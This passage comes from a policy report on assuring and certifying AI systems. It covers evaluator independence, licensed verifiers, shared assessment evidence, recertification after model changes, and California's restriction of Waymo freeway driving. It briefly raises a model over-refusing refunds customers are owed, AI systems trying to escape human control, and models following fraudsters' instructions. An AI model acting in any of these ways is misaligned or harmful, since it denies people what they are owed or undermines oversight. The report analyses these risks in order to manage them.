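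METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that the evaluators were willing to disagree with their host.

Critics doubt that this is enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any power it has. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the autumn assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. That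 removes the usual financial conflict of interest, but an evaluator can depend on a developer for access to its models, much as a certifier depends on its clients for fees.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to test it, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. More independence would not fix that, so Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that many researchers can work on the methods. This seems right for research on misalignment, which does not yet have an equivalent of the bank's refund clause. Until it does, an assessor's report on misalignment is closer to an expert opinion than to a certificate, and regulators should treat it that way.

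### Who can remove an assessor

An assessor with no reason to fear losing its licence has only its reputation at stake. Accreditation is supposed to make that loss a real threat, but UKAS's record with the Grenfell certifier shows that an accreditation body can be too trusting. UKAS watched the first AI certifiers at work before accrediting them, but this kind of check shows little about how a certifier behaves when it isn't being observed.

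A stronger check is for the accreditation body to repeat some of the certifier's assessments without warning. If one in ten of the certifier's certificates should have been refused, repeating 30 assessments chosen at random gives a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one bad certificate. For the bank's scheme, 30 repeats of a £9,500 refund test would cost £285,000, which is a lot for a scheme with 50 certified agents but not for one with 1,000.

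Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards would need final government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. Keeping these powers separate from assessment would avoid the conflict at AIUC, which accredits the auditors for its own standard. It would also avoid the weakness exposed by the crashes of the 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees had carried out the regulator's checks.

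### Licensed verifiers and legal protection

Under another proposal, a state would license private "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems against safety goals that the state sets. Developers could choose whether to apply, and those who passed would get some protection in court if they were later sued over harm caused by the system.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, is the best-known example. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general license the verifiers, which it called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. A developer could use certification as a defence in a lawsuit over injury or property damage. The attorney general could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence, ignored its own plan, failed to keep up with the technology, or certified a system that then caused significant harm.

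Supporters, including the non-profit Fathom, argue that governments can't hire enough experts or rewrite their rules fast enough to keep up with AI. Competing verifiers could develop better tests, and the state would only have to judge whether those tests achieve its goals. Legal protection would give developers a reason to pay for an assessment that no law requires. Developers would also know in advance what counts as reasonable care, which a court might otherwise take years to decide.

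The main fear is that developers will shop for the most lenient verifier. The legal protection makes this worse, because a lenient certificate would protect a developer in court just as well as a strict one. Revocation after a disaster comes too late for the victims, who may already have lost their claim. In Europe, a presumption of conformity helps a company with the regulator, but it did not bind the Irish courts in the dispute over the cracked youth centre. SB 813 would have gone further by shifting part of the loss from the developer to the person harmed. It could also give the developer's insurer less reason to demand safeguards against claims that a certificate can defeat.

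Some of these problems have practical remedies. The state could assign verifiers by lot, publish every failed application, and deny protection to a developer that withheld information. It could also limit the protection to harms that the verifier tested for. A certificate for the bank's agent would then help in a dispute about wrongful refunds but not in one about mortgage advice. A weaker protection would treat the certificate as evidence of care that the injured person could rebut.

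California's legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025. At the federal level, the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Anthropic describes it as a pledge by companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A pledge can give evaluators access to companies, but it gives no public body the power to license evaluators or revoke their licenses.

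## Reusing evidence and keeping certificates valid as systems change

A certificate describes a system as it was when the assessor tested it. The bank's agent depends on other companies for its language model, its speech software and the cloud service that runs both. The bank can't repeat all of their tests, so its certifier has to decide which of their results to accept. Any of these companies could change its part a week later, and the accepted results would no longer describe the product in use.

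CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) examines who should be accountable for which risks when several independent companies contribute to one AI product. The EU's AI Act partly answers this for high-risk systems by requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But the Act doesn't specify what the evidence should look like, so each bank and supplier could end up negotiating a different set.

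### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software and standards projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026 to write a common set of specifications. Six of its 13 founding members mainly use AI in their own products and services: Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens. Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply models, platforms or chip designs. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia sells tools for AI compliance, and Armilla insures AI.

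Appia plans two layers of specifications. The "Requirements and Guidance" layer will cover what is required, building on existing standards such as those from ISO/IEC. The "Assessment Enablement" layer will cover how an assessor checks it. Both will consist of modules, so each company needs only those for the part it controls. According to Nemko Digital (2026), the specifications will also give companies a shared way to name the part being examined and to divide responsibility for it.

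The modules are supposed to allow "evidence pass-through". If the model supplier shows that its model meets the relevant modules, the bank can rely on that evidence without repeating the work. The bank still has to test what it added, such as its instructions and the connection to its payment system, and it remains accountable for how it uses the agent.

Most of this is still a plan:

| Part of the plan | Position in early December 2026 |
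|---|---|
| Detailed specifications | Nemko expected them in August, but none appears to be public |
| Evidence pass-through | Appia has explained the principle |
| A certification scheme | Appia has not decided whether to develop or own one |
| An advisory board for academia, government and civil society | Appia says it will form one |
| Legal recognition | Appia claims none |

Supporters' best argument for reusing evidence is that it spreads the cost of an audit. Brundage and colleagues put even a limited audit of a frontier developer at $300,000 or more, more than any bank would pay to check a refund agent. If 1,000 customers of the same model could share a $300,000 audit, it would cost them $300 each. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI expects clearer and more reusable evidence when different organisations develop the model and the application. Dawson, an insurer,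 wants evidence that lets an underwriter tell an unsupported assertion from a system assessed against credible criteria.

Reusing evidence also repeats any mistakes in it. If the shared audit missed a fault, 1,000 certificates would be wrong, and an insurer could face claims on many of them at once. The insurer should therefore record which certificates rely on the same evidence, as it would record which clients share a cloud provider.

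No regulator has promised to accept the results, and the Appia Foundation calls conformity with its specifications "a technical result, not a legal status". Turning a specification into an international standard could give it more weight. OpenChain Project, another Linux Foundation effort, did this with its rules for managing open-source licences, now ISO/IEC 5230. But OpenChain keeps its specifications to "what and why" and avoids the "how", whereas Appia's second layer is all about how, and agreeing on how a company should test its agent is much harder than agreeing that it should.

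There are also doubts about who writes the specifications. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* argues for a neutral host because a framework from any one large vendor would probably have been self-interested. A neutral host can stop one vendor from favouring itself, but it can't stop the vendors from agreeing on requirements that suit them all. Only Appia's members write its specifications, and ten of the 13 founders make or use the kind of system to be assessed. The executive director, Craig Shank, spent 16 years at Microsoft, most recently as vice president of standards, according to the OECD profile *Craig Shank*. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes a wider pattern in which regulated companies do standard-setting work that legislators had expected public bodies to do.

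The members' interests partly conflict. Siemens and Mastercard want suppliers to prove as much as possible, while a model supplier would prefer to leave the difficult tests to its customers. This should produce some honest argument about who is responsible for what. It does less to help a bank customer who loses money, because both sides might be happy with a weak test. Appia could partly address this problem through open peer review of its drafts.

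### When a component's evidence carries over

Suppose a customer asks for the return of a fifteen-pound fee. The speech software transcribes this as "fifty", and the model correctly follows its instructions and refunds a fifty-pound fee that the customer did owe. The speech software may well be within its permitted error rate. If the agent depends on three components that each work 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three work on only 97% of calls.

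A supplier's evidence can also fail to apply because the bank uses the component differently. For example, the supplier may have tested the model with a safety filter that the bank later switched off because it kept blocking calls about fraud. The bank can usually reuse evidence about the component itself, such as who can access the model's files, where its training data came from, and whether it logs every action. Evidence about how often the component causes harm transfers poorly, because that rate depends on the callers, the instructions and what the agent is allowed to do.

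The bank should therefore start from its own use of the agent and then look for evidence. tairc's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* gives government buyers similar advice, saying that the agency should write the first evidence file itself instead of building its case around whatever the vendor already publishes. The bank then needs to know the test conditions for each result it borrows. OpenAI's list of what outside evaluations should disclose is a good start. It includes the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods and resources the testers had for bringing out its abilities, and their checks on the results. The bank's certifier can compare these details with the bank's agent and reject a result if a difference could plausibly affect it.

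Regulators, certification bodies and insurers also need to know which components a system contains. An AI bill of materials lists its models, data and software. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rashno, Suriyawongkul and colleagues, 2025) describes how a community developed a format for these inventories by extending an ISO/IEC standard for ordinary software inventories. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), such inventories could help people respond quickly to newly discovered weaknesses. An insurer with 500 client companies that learned of a fault in one version of a model could search their inventories the same day, instead of writing to each company and waiting for an answer. But inventories rely on suppliers' labels, so if a supplier changes a model without changing its version number, every inventory that lists the model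 will be wrong.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the model supplier tells the bank that it will retire the current model in 60 days and offers a newer one. The new model does better on every public benchmark, so the bank's managers want to switch at once and keep the certificate. Some of the evidence behind the certificate doesn't depend on the model, but most of the test results do.

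| Evidence | After the switch |
|---|---|
| The £50 limit and hourly cap in the payment system | Still stands, once an engineer confirms that the new model has no other way to send payments |
| The bank's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Still stands, and the auditor can examine at the next visit how the bank handled the switch |
| The drill that timed how fast staff stop an attack | Still stands if the alarm comes from the payment system, but not if it depends on the agent's own reports |
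| The definition of a failure and the marking guide | Still stand, but two assessors should mark 100 new calls, because the new model may fail in unfamiliar ways |
| The 4,750 scripted calls | Rerun in full with new scripts |
| The test that the agent pays refunds customers are owed | Rerun, because a more cautious model may refuse too many |
| The two-week attack by four testers | Rerun, because different attacks work on different models |
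| The supplier's own test results | Replace with results for the new model |
| The agent's record of errors and claims | Keep as history, but do not count it as experience with the new model |

The scripted calls cost £9,500 at £2 each. The attack costs £32,000, for four testers working ten days at £800 a day each, so the bank will be most tempted to skip it, even though it is the test most relevant to a large loss. A standard could reasonably allow a shorter attack where an hourly cap limits that loss, and require the full two weeks where nothing limits it.

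The bank can find many of the differences cheaply before paying for any of these tests. It can run the new model on last month's refund calls without letting it issue refunds, and have staff read only the calls where the two models decide differently. This won't reveal errors that both models make. It also works only up to the point in a call where the new model says something different from the old one, because nobody knows how the customer would have replied.

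The certifier should decide whether the certificate still covers the agent. ISO/IEC 17065 already requires certified companies to report changes that might affect their compliance, but the bank has an interest in calling a change minor, as Boeing did when it gave MCAS more power. A standard can reduce disputes by listing the changes that always need the certifier's decision before release, such as a new model, a new tool or a higher payment limit. The bank's loan agent is different, because the AI Act lets most credit-scoring providers assess themselves. The bank must redo that assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a change of purpose or an unplanned change that affects compliance, but the bank is also the first to judge whether a change counts.

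The insurer may hear nothing unless the policy requires it. English law obliges a company to present its risks fairly when it buys or renews cover, but generally not to report later changes. The policy should therefore require the bank to tell the insurer before the switch:

- the old and new versions, and the date of the switch
- the number of failures and trials in the new tests, including any failed attempts
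- any change to the agent's tools, limits or tasks
- whether the old model will stay available as a backup.

If the supplier moves 400 of the insurer's clients to the new model on the same night, a fault will reach all of them at once. Moving only 20 in the first week gives the insurer a chance to notice the fault while it affects few clients. One bank can't demand a gradual switch from a large supplier, but a standard could make it a condition for the supplier's own certificate.

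### Tools for keeping a certificate current

The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* recommends periodic re-auditing and monitoring throughout an AI system's life. Neither has to involve repeating the whole assessment. The costs below are rough guesses for the bank's refund agent, based on £1,000 for a day of an auditor's time and £5 for each call staff have to take over.

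| Tool | Trigger | Cost to the bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance audit | A date, usually once a year | £3,000 for three days | The agent may change the day after the visit |
| Scheduled retest | A date, such as every quarter | £38,000 a year for four full refund tests | Slow to notice a change between tests |
| Change plan approved in advance | A change that the plan describes | £10,000 for the review, plus the tests at each change | Does not cover changes that nobody foresaw |
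| Incident reporting | Harm or a near miss | Staff time, and perhaps lawsuits | Misses failures that nobody notices |
| Suspension or withdrawal | A failed test, a hidden change or a serious incident | About £8,000 a month while staff take the calls | Usually comes after some harm |

Full retests are a poor way to catch an unannounced change. Suppose an update raises the agent's rate of wrong answers about savings penalties to 1%. If 20,000 customers a year ask and each wrong answer costs the customer £300, a yearly retest finds the problem after six months on average, by which time 100 customers have lost a total of £30,000. A quarterly retest reduces the average loss to £7,500, spread across 25 customers.

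A small monthly test works better and costs much less. The laboratory makes 300 calls and raises the alarm if two or more go wrong. This costs £600 a month, or £7,200 a year. The test has an 80% chance of catching the 1% failure rate each month, so on average about 13 customers are affected before the alarm. If the agent's real failure rate is still 1 in 2,000, the chance of a false alarm in any month is only 1%. Three hundred calls are too few to show that the agent meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the bank still needs the full test when it knows something has changed.

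Incident reports take little effort but need a clear trigger. The AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if someone has died. The bank's wrongful refunds would not count as serious under the Act, so the certifier's contract should set its own threshold, such as any hour in which the agent reaches its refund cap.

### Change plans approved in advance

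The FDA had to solve this problem for medical devices that use machine learning. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which discourages it from improving the model. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes it describes without new permission.

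In its guidance, the FDA expects a plan to describe the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change. The plan should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. The FDA recommends keeping the number of changes small. A change outside the plan, or one that fails the plan's tests, gets no exemption.

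The bank could write a similar plan for its refund agent. It might cover any newer model from the same supplier, as long as the agent keeps the same tools and limits, passes tests on 4,750 new calls and a new attack, and can return to the old model within an hour. It would not cover a refund limit of £500 or advice on mortgages. The certifier would review the plan once and then check a sample of the changes. The bank would avoid weeks of waiting at each switch but would still pay the full cost of testing.

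Such a plan can let quality slip gradually if it compares each version only with the one before. If every update may be up to 10% worse than its predecessor, the fifth could be 61% worse than the version the certifier approved. The bank's plan avoids this by using a fixed pass mark. American law similarly requires a manufacturer claiming that a new device is equivalent to an older one to compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one later changed under such a plan. The bank should also report every model it tried, just as a laboratory should report every attempt at a test.

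Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them in the original assessment and documented them. The main difficulty under both laws is predicting the changes. A manufacturer of a heart monitor can predict that the device will be retrained on data from more patients, but a bank can't predict what next year's model will be able to do. For example, a model that has become better at following instructions may also do more of what a fraudster tells it to do.

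### California narrows Waymo's permission

Withdrawing a whole certificate is so disruptive that a certifier may hesitate to do it. It is often better to remove permission for only the part that failed, as California did with Waymo in November 2026.

ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025) reported the start of Waymo's freeway rides. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active freeway construction zones. Restrictions and corrective measures followed, but in early November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from 11 November. The order applies to Waymo's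 permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Waymo could still drive on city streets. It also stopped using freeways in other states, which the DMV could not require. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reports that recalls followed within days.

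The order is consistent with Waymo's excellent injury record, which comes from surface streets. The DMV also acted on repeated mistakes instead of waiting for enough injuries to compare with human drivers. Its rules make it easier to intervene before then. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must report system failures, stranded cars and hard braking, and that the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions.

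The certifier should find out why a failure happened before deciding that the rest of the system can continue, because the same cause may affect other uses. If Waymo's cars misread the signs of a closed lane, they may do the same on a city street, though at lower speed. Similarly, if the bank responds to wrongful refunds by taking away the agent's power to pay, an agent that has misunderstood the fee rules will still give customers wrong advice about them.

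The restriction will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. The first round of corrections did not prevent another incident, so the DMV has good reason to ask for more than a description of the repair. If the cars handled 3,000 varied closures without an error, the rule for zero failures would give 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo could run some of these tests in simulation or on a test track, and the order appears to leave it free to test on freeways with a safety driver. A standard should set such a condition in advance. Otherwise the company will argue that its repair is enough, and the regulator will have no agreed way to check.

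### Revising the standard itself

Even if the bank's agent never changed, fraudsters would find new attacks and the old test would become too easy. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is too slow for such a test, while AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter. But assessors, courts and insurers need a text that lasts longer than a quarter. With 2,500 certified firms, an insurer would need about three years of claims under one edition to collect the 7,300 policy-years in the earlier example. A court hearing a case in 2030 about advice from 2027 would have to work out which of a dozen quarterly editions described reasonable care at the time.

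The drafters can avoid most of this conflict by dividing the standard in two. The main text would define a failure, set the required limits on payments and list the categories of incident, and would change every three years on a fixed date. An annex would contain the attack methods and the rules for writing scripts, and could change every quarter. Whenever the annex changes, the laboratory should run the old and new tests on the same 50 agents. If 45 pass the old test and 38 pass the new one, insurers know that certificates issued before and after the change don't mean the same thing.

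A new edition of the main text also needs a transition period, during which certificates under either edition are valid. Companies had three years to move to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. The right length depends largely on how fast assessors can work. If 1,000 agents hold certificates and seven certifiers can each reassess five agents a month, reassessing them all would take about 29 months. A one-year deadline would force each certifier to reassess twelve a month, probably by spending less time on each.

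During a long transition, companies may rush to get certified under the easier old edition before it disappears. To limit this, the scheme owner can stop issuing new certificates under the old edition after three months and let existing ones continue until the transition ends. Fixes for dangerous loopholes should apply to everyone much sooner. For example, if reviewers discover that an agent can pass while cancelling customers' future fees, the certifier can run one extra test on every certified agent within weeks.
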